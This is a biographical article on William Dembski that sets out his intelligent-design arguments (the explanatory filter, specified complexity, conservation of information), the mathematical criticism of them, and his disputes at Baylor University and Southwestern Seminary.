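# William A. Dembski: mathematician, intelligent-design theorist and critic of artificial general intelligence

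## Education and the argument of The Design Inference

William A. Dembski (born 1960) is an American mathematician, philosopher and theologian who gave the intelligent-design movement its main mathematical argument. Intelligent design is the claim that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. The standard example is the flagellum, a rotating filament that some bacteria use to swim. Mainstream science rejects intelligent design as a scientific theory. In the *Bill Dembski Interview* (2012), conducted by his friend James Barham and since updated by Dembski, he recalls a historian of science counting more than 100 professional societies with formal statements against it. He knows of no scientific body that has since endorsed intelligent design or even taken a neutral position, and he attributes the statements to politics. In 2005 a US federal judge, John Jones, ruled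 in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* that intelligent design is not science and that a Pennsylvania school district could not promote it in biology classes.

Dembski has more recently written against the idea that machines can match human intelligence. He is now Distinguished Scholar of Mathematics and Philosophy of Science at Cornerstone University, a Christian university in Michigan. Its profile page, *Dr. William A. Dembski*, lists seven degrees.

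### Training

Dembski earned his first two degrees, in psychology and statistics, at the University of Illinois at Chicago. He completed a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Chicago in 1988, with a thesis on chaos and probability under the physicist Leo Kadanoff and the probabilist Patrick Billingsley. He then held three postdoctoral posts. He worked on mathematics at MIT and on physics back in Chicago, and then joined Princeton's computer science department, where he studied cryptography and complexity theory. He returned to the University of Illinois at Chicago for a second doctorate, in philosophy, which he completed in 1996. That year he also earned a Master of Divinity at Princeton Theological Seminary and became a fellow of the Discovery Institute, the Seattle think tank behind the intelligent-design movement.

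His mathematics and physics mentors advised against the second doctorate. Dembski told Barham he thought academics were failing to see God as an agent with real causal powers in the world. He chose philosophy because "philosophy of" can go in front of the name of almost any field, so it was a convenient place to ask whether divine action is detectable. He knew he would have to put the question in terms that secular philosophers could accept.

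Dembski says his doubts about evolution came from probability, not scripture. His father taught evolution at college level, and Dembski still accepted it when he became a Christian in 1979. A year later, when he was reading about the origin of life, the idea that chemistry had formed the first cell unaided seemed to him about as improbable as a fair coin landing heads a thousand times in a row. Ten heads in a row will turn up if you keep tossing for an hour or two, but nobody expects a thousand. In much of his later work, he tries to turn this intuition into a calculation.

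Dembski developed the argument in response to an opponent's book, *The Blind Watchmaker*, which he read at MIT. In it, the biologist Richard Dawkins writes that complicated things have some quality, "specifiable in advance", that random chance alone is very unlikely to produce. Dembski adopted this idea but rejected Dawkins's claim that natural selection gets around the improbability by preserving small improvements one after another. He thought Dawkins had merely asserted this. To critics who call probability irrelevant here, he answers that biologists cite experiments in which selection produces a new function with high probability. If high probabilities can support Darwinism, he reasons, low ones can count against it. In 1991 he presented a first version of the argument to an association of Christian mathematicians, but it still lacked an account of which patterns count.

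### The explanatory filter

*The Design Inference*, which Cambridge University Press published in 1998, grew out of the philosophy dissertation and supplied that account. Dembski takes no position on evolution in the book. He describes a method and illustrates it with plagiarism, faked data and ballot rigging. Within a month, he openly stated his views on biology in the conference volume *Mere Creation*.

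Dembski calls his method for inferring design the explanatory filter. An investigator considers three kinds of explanation for an event in a fixed order, which Wesley Elsberry set out in a 1999 review for the National Center for Science Education. If the event had a high probability, she attributes it to regularity, meaning the working of natural law. If it had an intermediate probability, she attributes it to chance. If it had a low probability, she infers design only if the event also fits a pattern that she can describe independently of it, and otherwise attributes it to chance.

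Dembski calls the independent pattern a specification, and an event that is both very improbable and specified has specified complexity. "Complexity" here means improbability, which has confused many readers. The idea extends the significance tests of the statistician Ronald Fisher. In Fisher's procedure, the researcher picks a rejection region before the experiment, a set of outcomes so unlikely under the chance hypothesis that she will give the hypothesis up if one of them occurs. Choosing the region beforehand stops her from fitting it to a result she has already seen. Dembski thinks this requirement is too strict. A codebreaker finds the key only after intercepting the message, but once the key yields readable text, nobody doubts that someone wrote it.

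So Dembski needs a rule for separating good after-the-fact patterns from those merely fitted to the event. Call the event E, the chance hypothesis H and the investigator's background knowledge I. He requires that, if H is true, the background knowledge does not change the probability of E (P(E | H & I) = P(E | H)). The investigator must also be able to use I to construct a description D that covers E, and P(D | H) must be small.

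How small the probability must be to rule out chance depends on how many opportunities there were for such an event to occur. To set a limit that would hold anywhere, Dembski multiplies generous estimates of the number of particles in the universe (10^80), the number of times per second a particle can change state (10^45) and the duration of the universe in seconds (10^25). He intends the product, 10^150, as an upper limit on the number of specified events in all of cosmic history. He then halves the reciprocal, so that even with that many opportunities the event would be less likely than not to occur by chance. The result, 1 in 2 × 10^150, is close to the probability of 500 heads in a row. He generally rounds it to 1 in 10^150.

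Dembski's main example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic election clerk in Essex County, New Jersey, who drew lots for the top line on the ballot, a position that gains a party some votes. Democrats got it 40 times out of 41. Any exact sequence of 41 fair draws has a probability of 2^-41, about 1 in 2.2 trillion, so the improbability of Caputo's particular sequence is not evidence against chance. Dembski instead asks how often fair draws would favor the Democrats at least this heavily. One sequence has no Republicans and 41 have exactly one, so the probability is 42 × 2^-41, or about 1 in 52 billion. Anyone who knew Caputo's party could have specified the pattern "at least 40 Democrats" before seeing the results. Dembski also rules out regularity, because there was no reason to think Caputo had innocently used a biased device. He is left with design, which here means cheating.

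The probability is far larger than 1 in 10^150, but it doesn't have to be that small, because the relevant opportunities are runs of ballot drawings, not particle events. By Dembski's one-half rule, chance would become an acceptable explanation again only if there were about 36 billion such runs.

### The objection to elimination

Fitelson, Stephens and Sober (1999), in *How Not to Detect Design*, think the evidence does point to cheating, but they reject Dembski's way of getting there. Somebody using the filter works out how improbable the evidence is under chance and never asks how probable it would be under design. The three philosophers would compare the two. They imagine an urn that holds either 10% or 1% green balls, from which someone draws ten balls and gets seven green. Both hypotheses make this result wildly improbable, so a rule of rejecting whatever makes the evidence improbable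 throws out both, and one of them is true. The sensible verdict is that the draw favors the 10% urn. (It does so by a factor of about 7.5 million.)

They also doubt the cosmic bound. Even if intelligent beings can only ever write down N descriptions of events, those beings might still have a well-confirmed theory on which some event they described had a probability below 1 in 2N.

Dembski replied in *Another Way to Detect Design?*, an essay on the Metanexus website. He writes that people routinely reject hypotheses without having a rival, and that nobody needs a theory that the moon is nylon before giving up the theory that it is cheese. His better argument concerns the Caputo case. The observed outcome is one particular sequence of draws, but his critics speak of Democrats coming first on "all or almost all" of the ballots, which is a whole class of sequences. Dembski says they got that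 class from a Fisher-style rejection region without admitting it.

The objection to their wording is fair, but the comparison still holds. If a cheat gives his own party the top line 95% of the time, the probability of the exact sequence is about 0.6%, some 14 billion times its probability under a fair draw. This calculation uses no class of sequences, but it does assume how a cheating Democrat behaves, which is easy to do for a county clerk. Nobody has a comparable assumption about the designer of a flagellum, and Dembski told Barham that conclusions about divine attributes lie beyond the reach of his methods. The central disagreement seems to be whether such assumptions are needed. Elimination attracts Dembski because it requires none about the designer, while his critics think that without them there is no hypothesis to test.

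Elimination is also difficult because the investigator has to rule out every chance explanation, not only those she has thought of. Dembski accepts this in the book, writing that before using the filter "we need to know what probability distribution(s), if any, were operating". Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, offer a historical case. In 1967 the astronomer Jocelyn Bell picked up radio pulses spaced 1.337 seconds apart, on one occasion for half an hour without a break. Her group half-jokingly named the source LGM-1, for "little green men". They gave up on intelligence when more such sources appeared in other parts of the sky, because they found it hard to believe that several separate civilizations were doing the same thing. The sources were spinning neutron stars. Dembski could answer that so steady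 a pulse is plainly a regularity and that the filter would have classed it as one at the first step, but in 1967 nobody knew of a law that produced it.

### Specified complexity in living things

Calculating an organism's specified complexity requires a probability, which depends on what one chooses to count as chance. Elsberry and Shallit found that Dembski sometimes works from the process that actually produced the event and sometimes ignores that process and treats all possible outcomes as equally likely. He does both in *No Free Lunch*, his 2002 sequel, when discussing a toy program by Dawkins that starts from 28 random characters and, by copying, mutating and selecting, arrives at METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. Dembski first says the result has no complexity because the program was certain to reach it. A few pages later, he gives the same phrase a probability of 1 in 10^40 by treating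 all possible 28-character strings as equally likely.

This choice can change the result. Elsberry and Shallit have a computer start with an empty string and, in each round, pick a random bit and add it to both ends. After n rounds the string is a palindrome 2n bits long. Only one in 2^n strings of that length is a palindrome, and "palindrome" is a clear specification. So if all strings are treated as equally likely, 500 rounds of this simple random procedure produce specified complexity beyond the cosmic bound. Dembski holds that no combination of law and chance can do this.

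Dembski could answer this problem as he does for snowflakes. He says ice crystals are symmetrical because of the properties of water, so they count as regularity. The palindromes could count as regularity too, but then the same reasoning must apply to natural selection. If natural selection makes a flagellum reasonably likely, the flagellum has no specified complexity either, and one cannot know that it has any until one has shown that evolution could not produce it. Specified complexity would then be a conclusion of the biological argument and could not be used to settle it.

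In a later version of the theory, Dembski applies his argument to the bacterial flagellum, which he describes as a "bidirectional rotary motor-driven propeller". He allows for 10^20 patterns that are just as simple to state and 10^120 opportunities in the history of the universe. He therefore infers design if the probability of the flagellum arising by chance is below about 1 in 10^140. He conceded that nobody had yet calculated this probability precisely. His approach assumes that the parts came together at random, which he justifies with the biochemist Michael Behe's claim that the flagellum is irreducibly complex, meaning that it stops working if any part is missing.

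In *Evolution's Logic of Credulity*, a reply to the biologist Allen Orr, Dembski argues that irreducible complexity rules out direct evolution, in which a system gets steadily better at one job, but not indirect evolution, in which the parts did other jobs first. His only objection to indirect evolution is that no one has produced a detailed and testable indirect route to an irreducibly complex system. That objection rests on the state of the evidence, and his probabilistic argument adds nothing to it.

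### Conservation of information

If specified complexity cannot arise by law and chance, it must come from somewhere else. In *No Free Lunch*, Dembski turned this into a law that natural causes can pass specified complexity along but never originate it. He compares this to a Dürer woodcut, in which the print gets its design from the block, which got it from Dürer.

The Dawkins program, for example, succeeds because it scores every string by its closeness to the target phrase, so someone has already put the phrase into the scoring rule, known in this field as the fitness function. Dembski calls this displacement, because the information has moved from the output to the rule. He backs the point with the "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, which show that no search method does better than blind search when averaged over all possible fitness functions.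 A method that does well must therefore suit its problem, and Dembski asks where that match came from.

He worked out the accounting with Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, in several papers, mainly *Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009). Suppose blind search finds a target with probability 1/1024. The difficulty of the problem, which they call endogenous information, is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, or 10 bits. If an assisted search succeeds with probability 1/2, the remaining difficulty, which they call exogenous information, is 1 bit. The difference of 9 bits is active information, which measures how much the assistance helped. By this measure, Dawkins's program, which is sure to succeed, has about 133 bits of active information.

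The contested step is in *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010), which asks how much information it takes to find a good search in the first place. Suppose the available searches succeed, on average, no more often than blind search does, 1 time in 1024. Then at most 1 in 512 of them can succeed half the time, because a larger share would by itself pull the average above 1/1024. Anyone picking a search blindly has at most a 1/512 chance of getting one that good, which corresponds to at least 9 bits of information. A search that succeeds half the time also gains 9 bits over blind search, so finding it takes at least as much information as it provides.

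The arithmetic is sound. Everything hangs on the supposition about the average, and so on which searches one includes and how one weights them.

In a review of *No Free Lunch* for *BioSystems*, the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit pointed out a more basic gap in Dembski's earlier proof. According to Shallit (2002), Dembski spends three pages appearing to prove that no mathematical function can generate specified complexity, then remarks that he had left out the possibility that functions "might add information". He repairs the proof by also counting the information in the function, but does not say how to measure it. Elsberry and Shallit tried the obvious method on the Dawkins program, treating its scoring rule as a random pick from all possible scoring rules. This gave the rule 5.8 × 10^40 bits of information, although it can be written in a few dozen characters of code.

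Dembski has long answered mathematical criticism by saying that he never claimed a proof. In 2002 he told one critic that he was no more offering a strict proof than physicists offer one for the conservation of energy. He said much the same twenty years later to the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse, who quotes him in *A reply to Dembski's review of my book* (2022). If his law is comparable to the conservation of energy, it needs the kind of evidence physicists have, a great many measurements. Elsberry and Shallit found sixteen things in Dembski's books to which he ascribes specified complexity without any calculation, including phone numbers and a pianist's performance of Liszt, and four for which he gives some mathematics.

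### Wolpert's review

Wolpert himself reviewed the book. His review, reposted on a discussion forum as *Wolpert's review of NFL* (2002), is best known for the complaint that Dembski's argument is "written in jello", too vague to be judged right or wrong. Wolpert also criticizes biologists, calling them "horribly confused defenders of their field", and grants that a proper use of the theorems could in principle expose a real mystery. His technical objection is that the theorems concern a search over one fixed fitness function, whereas evolving species keep changing the conditions for one another. Recent results indicated that the theorems fail in that situation, known as co-evolution.

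Dembski replied that his point was displacement and that the theorems were only one instance of it. He says he had the core idea before he heard of the theorems. He and Wolpert resumed the argument by email in 2005, when Dembski sent a new paper to a list of his critics. Elsberry, who was on the list, described the exchange in *Dembski and "No Free Lunch", Reprise* (2005) on The Panda's Thumb. Wolpert sent a paper on free lunches in co-evolution. Dembski said his own result "subsumed" it, and Wolpert asked him to read the paper before criticizing it.

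Falling back on displacement partly answers the complaint about co-evolution, since one can ask where any successful process got its advantage. It is a weaker answer to an objection from the biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English. Chaotic functions dominate an average over all fitness functions, and on these, changing a single letter of a genome is as drastic as scrambling the whole. In the real world, physical interactions weaken with distance, so small changes mostly have small effects, and a process that builds on small improvements can make progress. Winston Ewert, who works with Dembski, accepted much of this. In a passage quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015), he agrees that weak long-range interactions would smooth the fitness landscape and so be "a source of some active information".

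Dembski's argument against evolution depends on how much active information ordinary physics supplies. If physics supplies enough for evolution to work, Dembski can still ask where that information came from, but that question is about the origin of natural law and doesn't challenge Darwin's theory. If physics supplies too little, somebody has to show the shortfall for actual organisms. The notes to *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*, a January 2026 ID the Future podcast with Dembski, give the law of conservation of information as the principle that a search redistributes information from pre-existing sources and never gets it from nothing. A biologist could accept that wording and name the environment as the source.

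## The Discovery Institute and the dispute at Baylor University, 1996 to 2007

By 1996 Dembski had two doctorates but no permanent university post. That year the Discovery Institute made him one of the first research fellows of its new Center for the Renewal of Science and Culture, now called the Center for Science and Culture. In *The Rise and Fall of Baylor University's Michael Polanyi Center*, an online collection of memos, letters and press reports, Dembski says the fellowship paid him a full salary, which let him do research full-time. A *Houston Chronicle* article in the collection puts the salary at $40,000 to $50,000 a year. He later became a senior fellow and remained one until he resigned in 2016.

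The fellowship also brought Dembski into a campaign whose strategist, the Berkeley law professor Phillip Johnson, wanted to drive a "wedge" into the dominance of evolutionary theory by getting design discussed at respectable academic gatherings. Johnson counted Dembski among the "key wedge figures". An internal plan that surfaced in 1999 called for conferences "in significant academic settings" where design theorists could confront their opponents. For schools, the institute's slogan became "teach the controversy", meaning that biology classes should cover criticisms of evolution.

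Dembski argued in an article that intelligent design is a scientific theory worth teaching in public school science classes, but he opposed laws that would require teaching it or give it equal time. He also sometimes helped local activists. According to the philosopher Barbara Forrest, a critic of the movement, he held a book signing in Washington State for parents backing a biology teacher in a dispute over an intelligent-design textbook, *Of Pandas and People*.

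### The Michael Polanyi Center

Baylor, a Baptist university in Waco, Texas, was the first U.S. university to devote a research center to intelligent design. Its president, Robert Sloan, was a New Testament scholar who wanted both to raise Baylor's academic standing and to strengthen its Christian identity. Sloan met Dembski in 1996 at a Christian summer camp near Waco and let him know he wanted him on the faculty.

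Michael Beaty, the philosopher who ran Baylor's Institute for Faith and Learning, approached Dembski by phone in February 1999. Dembski already had a salary and didn't want an ordinary faculty job, so he asked for a center to direct. Beaty and the provost, Donald Schmeltekopf, interviewed him and requested a written plan. There was no search committee. That summer Baylor also hired Dembski's friend Bruce Gordon, a philosopher of physics, as associate director.

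Dembski wanted the center to be a counterpart to the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. He planned for postdoctoral fellows, summer workshops and a professional society for design theorists, and he hoped Baylor would hire Michael Behe by the third year. He wrote that the center must avoid "at all costs" any impression of proselytizing, and he proposed day-long debates with opponents. In 2005 he added a note calling that paragraph of the plan incredibly naive, because the center's opponents had been "out to kill" it from the start.

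The center opened quietly in October 1999. It was named for Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who had argued that biology cannot be reduced to physics and chemistry. A $100,000 book prize from the Templeton Foundation let Dembski start ahead of schedule. His contract ran from February 1, 2000, to May 31, 2005.

Many professors learned of the center from its website. In January 2000 an Illinois colleague asked the Baylor biologist Richard Duhrkopf whether the university really had one, and he replied, "We would never do anything that dumb." Schmeltekopf later told the *Houston Chronicle* that the administration had expected opposition and tried to avoid it by "laying low".

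### The conference and the senate vote

The center's first big event, a conference called The Nature of Nature, ran from April 12 to 15, 2000. It asked whether science has to assume that nature is all there is. The speakers included two Nobel laureates, the physicist Steven Weinberg and the cell biologist Christian de Duve. Many of the speakers opposed intelligent design. Before the conference, Forrest wrote to speakers to warn them that the program concealed a creationist project. By her count, at least 10 of the 31 confirmed participants belonged to Dembski's network.

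One speaker withdrew, and many Baylor scientists stayed away. De Duve ended the final dinner with a toast to the good spirit of the exchanges. The program supports Dembski's claim that this was a real debate. It also gave his side about a third of the platform at a major university, as the wedge plan had called for.

Three days later the faculty senate asked the administration to dissolve the center. The minutes for April 18, in Baylor Faculty Senate's *Faculty Senate Meeting* (2000), give the vote as 27 to 2 with one abstention, though some press reports had it as 26 to 2. The senators did not vote on intelligent design itself. Their chair, the philosopher Robert Baird, had argued in the April issue of the Baylor Faculty Senate's *Faculty Senate Newsletter* (2000) for closing the center and letting a faculty committee start again. He wrote that the center claimed to advance the understanding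 of science and to study its links with religion, yet nobody had consulted the science or religion departments, or the philosophers, although both directors had degrees in philosophy.

In *President Sloan Addresses Polanyi Center Issue*, Sloan refused to close the center, which he thought would be "a form of censorship." He thought the people complaining about procedure actually objected to the center's subject. As evidence, he pointed out that nobody had protested when the administration set up a Center for Jewish and American Studies at about the same time, also largely on its own initiative. He added that some professors had talked with Dembski and Gordon before the Polanyi Center existed.

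Baird checked this last claim for the May 2000 issue of Baylor's *Faculty Senate Newsletter*. He emailed every member of every science department, and none of those who replied reported being consulted. Three philosophers who heard Dembski speak on campus in spring 1999 told him that the talk was not about creating a center. The one exception Baird found was himself, since Beaty had mentioned the idea to him in an email in September 1999. Baird had advised Beaty to consult the biologists, but Beaty never did.

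The evidence supports the faculty on consultation, and Schmeltekopf's remark about laying low is nearly conclusive. Sloan was probably right that the subject made the difference. In March, professors had asked him in writing whether Baylor was institutionalizing "Intelligent Design Creationism". In June, seven members of the biology department and a psychologist wrote to a congressman that design was an old philosophical argument "dressed up as science". But the subject was also a reason to consult the faculty, because the administration knew that people would object to the center.

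### The congressional briefing

Dembski's complaint about academic freedom rests mainly on events in May, before the review committee had met. The Discovery Institute was organizing a May 10 briefing on intelligent design for members of Congress, and Dembski was on the program. Schmeltekopf had written in January that he saw no problem with Dembski testifying if Dembski could answer a few questions satisfactorily. Schmeltekopf later told the *Houston Chronicle* that Baylor had warned Dembski against it in February.

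On May 5 Dembski told the administration that he was going and that reporters would be there. Beaty urged him to withdraw, and the next day he did. According to Dembski, administrators then wanted him to say he had withdrawn because he discovered that the institute was politicizing design. His collection includes a statement to that effect, written for him in the first person. He refused to sign it because it was false; he had stayed home as a courtesy to his employers.

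He had other grievances. Baylor had pressed him to take his article on teaching design off his web page. It had also refused money he was raising for the conference, including $10,000 he was negotiating to get from Southern Baptist Theological Seminary and $4,000 from the Foundation for Thought and Ethics, which published *Of Pandas and People*. Baylor was a stronghold of moderate Southern Baptists, while the seminary was controlled by conservatives.

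On May 10 he wrote to Sloan that he would accept no more limits of this kind. The two sides began to negotiate his departure. He says Baylor eventually offered him $15,000 to give up his contract, and that he turned the offer down.

A university can reasonably keep the director of a research center out of a political event, but asking him to sign a false explanation is much harder to defend. Most of the details come from Dembski, but Schmeltekopf confirmed that Baylor had stopped him from speaking. In April, Sloan had publicly insisted that Dembski and Gordon "should be allowed to do their work".

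It is less clear how much academic freedom Dembski was entitled to. William Cooper, the Baylor philosopher who chaired the review committee, told the senators that the two men were administrative staff and did not have the academic freedom of faculty. But the secretary added a note to the October 17 minutes, Baylor Faculty Senate's *Faculty Senate Meeting* (2000), that Baylor's press releases called Dembski an "associate research professor".

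### The committee's report

The committee met on campus on September 8 and 9. Most of its members came from outside Baylor, and two of them, the historian Ronald Numbers and the philosopher Ernan McMullin, had spoken at the April conference. Another member, the biologist John Moore, told the Waco newspaper before the meeting that one had to regard Dembski's work "not as science, but as politics". Dembski later called the proceedings a star chamber. Moore's remark gives him some grounds for that complaint, but the committee's October 16 report was much milder than the remark.

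It contained four recommendations:

1. The Institute for Faith and Learning should be the home for work on science and religion at Baylor, and should not confine itself to a single theme such as design.
2. Research on "the logical structure of mathematical arguments for intelligent design" had "a legitimate claim to a place in current discussions" of religion and the sciences. The institute could include it "if it chooses" and "when carried out professionally".
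3. A committee of Baylor faculty should help plan and review the program.
4. The program should drop Polanyi's name.

The committee noted that Polanyi saw no need for a designing agency to explain the growing complexity of living things. The Polanyi Society's *Polanyi and Intelligent Design* reproduces the passage under a headline dissociating him from the intelligent design movement.

The committee did not rule on whether intelligent design is science. As an example of a response to Dembski in a professional journal, it cited only the critical paper by Fitelson, Stephens and Sober. Christianity Today reported that the committee had recognized design as "a legitimate scientific discipline", but the report contains no such statement. The National Center for Science Education more accurately called the report "decidedly lukewarm" about the center. Cooper told the senators that his committee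 had noted only two scholarly publications on intelligent design and was "not impressed with political activities and propaganda".

Sloan accepted all the recommendations. In the university's announcement, *Baylor Releases Polanyi Center Committee Report* (Brumley, 2000), he said he was "pleased that the central mission of the Center has been affirmed". He also conceded that the administration "could have and should have handled more effectively the program's implementation".

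### The "Waterloo" email

On October 17, the day the university released the report, Dembski issued a statement, which went to about 1,600 subscribers of a mailing list on science and religion. He announced "the triumph of intelligent design as a legitimate form of academic inquiry" and thanked the committee for its "unqualified affirmation" of his work. He wrote that the "dogmatic opponents" who had demanded the center's closure had "met their Waterloo", and commended Baylor for resisting "intolerant assaults on freedom of thought and expression". The committee had in fact qualified its endorsement of the research by attaching conditions in the next sentence.

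Jay Losey, who had succeeded Baird as senate chair, had welcomed the report. He now forwarded the email to Sloan. Beaty asked Dembski to retract it, but he refused, saying it was accurate and retracting it would mean giving in to censorship. On October 19 Baylor removed him as director and temporarily put Gordon in charge. Brumley (2000) reports in *Dembski Relieved Of Duties As Polanyi Center Director* that Beaty said the committee had stressed working collegially with the faculty, and that Dembski's actions since had "compromised his ability to serve as director". An Associated Press story, published in Deseret News as *Baylor fires think tank chief for his response to critics* (2000), called this a firing, but Dembski kept his research post.

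Dembski called it "intellectual McCarthyism". The editor John Wilson wrote in Christianity Today that the removal was "a terrible blot on Baylor's record". He said that opponents had been calling Dembski a stealth creationist for months, and that a book that had passed peer review at Cambridge University Press was legitimate scholarship by any reasonable standard.

Wilson has a point about the double standard, since nobody disciplined the critics for their language. But Dembski, unlike the critics, was running a program that had just been told to work with the faculty, so his email was a fair reason to want a different director. His removal is weaker evidence of a breach of academic freedom than the events of May, because he kept his salary and could continue his research.

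In a 2005 interview with the magazine *Christian Renewal*, Dembski explained the email differently. He said that the committee had in effect abolished the center, and that he had meant the Waterloo line as irony but his humorless opponents missed it. Sloan, he said, had then fired him "from a center that no longer existed". Yet in October 2000 he had written that the email accurately conveyed how he saw the outcome and that he had expected to proceed "full steam ahead". The earlier account is more likely to reflect what he thought at the time.

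Dembski spent the rest of his contract at the Institute for Faith and Learning with no teaching duties. Baylor was still paying him when he published *No Free Lunch*, and in the preface he thanked Sloan for the "uninterrupted time". In December 2001 he launched the professional society from his original plan as the International Society for Complexity, Information, and Design, independently of Baylor. When his contract ended in 2005, he moved to Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, whose money Baylor had turned down.

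### Kitzmiller v. Dover

That spring Dembski was also preparing to testify in *Kitzmiller v. Dover*. In October 2004 the Dover school board had decided to make students aware of gaps in Darwin's theory and of intelligent design as an alternative. A statement for ninth-grade biology classes referred students to *Of Pandas and People*, and eleven parents sued. The Discovery Institute opposed requiring schools to teach design, but Dembski agreed to testify as an expert for the board and wrote a report defending design as science.

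Dembski withdrew as a witness in June 2005 after the Thomas More Law Center, which was defending the board, would not agree to have a lawyer for the Foundation for Thought and Ethics present at his deposition. He was the foundation's academic editor, and its textbook was at issue in the case. Two other witnesses with ties to the Discovery Institute, Stephen Meyer and John Angus Campbell, also left over separate legal representation. Jeffrey Shallit, whom the parents had lined up to rebut Dembski, did not testify either. Behe presented most of the scientific case for the board, and nobody cross-examined Dembski on specified complexity.

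Forrest testified for the parents. She presented drafts of *Of Pandas and People* in which "intelligent design" had replaced "creationism" in otherwise similar passages. The change came after a 1987 Supreme Court decision that struck down a law requiring equal treatment for creation science.

On December 20, 2005, Judge Jones ruled that the Dover policy violated the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. He gave three reasons why intelligent design is not science: it invokes supernatural causes, it treats evidence against evolution as evidence for design, and scientists have refuted its attacks on evolution. The second reason bears on Dembski's explanatory filter, which infers design by eliminating the alternatives. Dembski could reply that the filter also requires an independent pattern, but he had given up the chance to argue this in court. Voters had replaced most of the board,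 and the new members did not appeal, so the ruling is binding only in that case.

### The Evolutionary Informatics Lab

Dembski's next dispute with Baylor involved Robert Marks, his co-author on conservation of information. In 2007 the two founded the Evolutionary Informatics Lab to study where successful searches get their information. A $30,000 grant paid for Dembski's part. It came from a foundation controlled by Brendan Dixon, a researcher at the Biologic Institute, which has close ties to the Discovery Institute. Marks put the lab's website on Baylor's server, and the university took the site down that summer.

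Baylor said that professors may not give the impression that their personal views are the university's. It offered to restore the site if a 108-word disclaimer accompanied any research that advanced intelligent design. Dembski maintains that Baylor removed the site because it dealt with intelligent design. The two explanations are compatible, since the terms of the disclaimer show that intelligent design was the view Baylor worried about appearing to endorse. The site moved to an outside server. Marks kept his professorship and went on publishing with Dembski.

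## Seminary posts, the 2016 departure and the return to intelligent design

Dembski's post at Baylor officially ended on May 31, 2005, according to Southern Baptist Texan's *Q&A*. The next day he became Carl F. H. Henry Professor of Theology and Science at Southern Baptist Theological Seminary in Louisville, Kentucky, where he founded a Center for Theology and Science. He left after one academic year. From 2006 to 2012 he was Research Professor in Philosophy at Southwestern Baptist Theological Seminary in Fort Worth, Texas. His last seminary post was a part-time one at Southern Evangelical Seminary in North Carolina, from 2012 to 2013. His online CV, *Life Work of Bill Dembski*, lists only two courses from that year, each taught in six days.

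He had not planned to teach in seminaries. He told Barham that they employed him "when just about no one else would hire me". He said most evangelical colleges would never hire a known design theorist, because Christians who accept evolution consider intelligent design bad theology as well as bad science. The seminaries gave him a light teaching load, and he stayed in the Waco area to keep working with Marks.

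In return, the seminaries wanted intelligent design to support traditional teaching about creation, and Dembski later admitted that he had gone along with this. He thinks the Discovery Institute made the same mistake with its wedge campaign. In his view, design would be further along as a science if its backers had valued it for its truth and left the politics aside, though he doubts that anyone would have funded it on those terms.

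### The End of Christianity

Dembski is an old-earth creationist. He accepts that the universe is billions of years old, but he rejects universal common ancestry and believes that God specially created Adam and Eve. Young-earth creationists, who think the earth is only a few thousand years old, commonly object that this position conflicts with the traditional Christian teaching about the Fall, the first sin of Adam and Eve. According to that teaching, the Fall brought suffering in nature, as well as human wickedness, into the world. On an old earth, animals were killing and parasitizing one another long before there were humans to sin.

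In *The End of Christianity* (2009), Dembski answers that the effects of the Fall need not come after it. He proposes that God, who knows the future, shaped the natural world from early on in response to a sin that humans had yet to commit. The Fall then comes first in the order of God's purposes, although it comes late in physical time. As a precedent, he cites the Christian belief, which his opponents share, that Christ's death also saved the faithful of the Old Testament, who had died centuries earlier.

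The precedent shows that Christians allow a later event to have earlier effects, but it does less to show that this arrangement would be just. Someone who is saved in advance receives a benefit, whereas the animals suffer for something nobody has done yet. Dembski calls the book speculative theology and says he isn't convinced of all its details. He also keeps it separate from his scientific claims. When Barham asked him about bad design, Dembski brought up parasites that seem designed to exploit their hosts. He referred readers to the book and said that natural evil is a problem for theology, not for intelligent design as such.

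He had hoped to win over young-earth creationists by removing their first objection. Instead, he says, the young-earth campaigner Ken Ham travelled the country calling him a heretic and urging people to write to his employers to get him fired. Dembski had also worked out in the book how a retroactive Fall would look if evolution were true. He doesn't think it is, but he received "email after email" accusing him of selling out the faith. He concluded that his critics' real concern had always been to preserve the most obvious reading of the first three chapters of Genesis, not to explain animal suffering, and that no solution to a problem about an old earth would change their minds.

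### Noah's flood and the meeting with Patterson

The most damaging review came from Tom Nettles, a young-earth creationist at Dembski's former seminary in Louisville, who attacked his reading of the Bible in the school's theological journal. At Southwestern, the trouble was mainly over a side issue near the end of the book, where Dembski suggested that if Christians have some latitude in interpreting the creation story, they also have some with Noah's flood, and that the flood was probably confined to the Middle East. Baptist News Global reports that Southwestern's president, Paige Patterson, met with Dembski to clarify this and other statements.

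Dembski (2016), in *Disillusion with Fundamentalism*, describes the meeting as his second star chamber, after the Baylor review committee. Patterson, the provost, the dean of theology and a senior professor were there. Patterson made it clear from the start that unless Dembski could quickly show that his theology was sound, he would have to leave his job at once, without finishing the academic year. Dembski had debts, a severely autistic son and a family still upset about Baylor, and he decided not to say what he really thought.

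In early 2010 the seminary issued a white paper in which the dean, David Allen, defended Dembski and accused Nettles of misunderstanding the book. In a four-paragraph statement included in the paper, Dembski wrote that the Bible seemed clearly to teach that the flood was historical, and that he would need to do more exegetical, historical and theological work before taking up the subject again. Andrea Bottaro, a biologist who wrote for The Panda's Thumb, pointed out that this wording left Dembski free to withdraw his recantation.

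In May 2016 Dembski said that Bottaro "got it exactly right" and that he had written just enough to keep his job. Without that threat to his job, he sees the flood story as having a theological purpose and being based on a local flood in the ancient Near East.

Patterson's account is milder. He said Dembski was quick to admit that he was wrong about the flood, but also that a denial of the Bible's trustworthiness "would have, of course, ended his relationship with the school", so the two men agree that Dembski's job was at stake. Dembski says that nobody asked him about the flood when he was hired, and that the statement of faith he had to accept, the *Baptist Faith and Message*, doesn't mention it. It does call all Scripture "totally true and trustworthy", which gave Patterson some basis for his position. Dembski could accept those words too. He considers himself an inerrantist, someone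 who believes that the Bible contains no errors, but he applies this to what the Bible actually teaches and not to its most literal reading.

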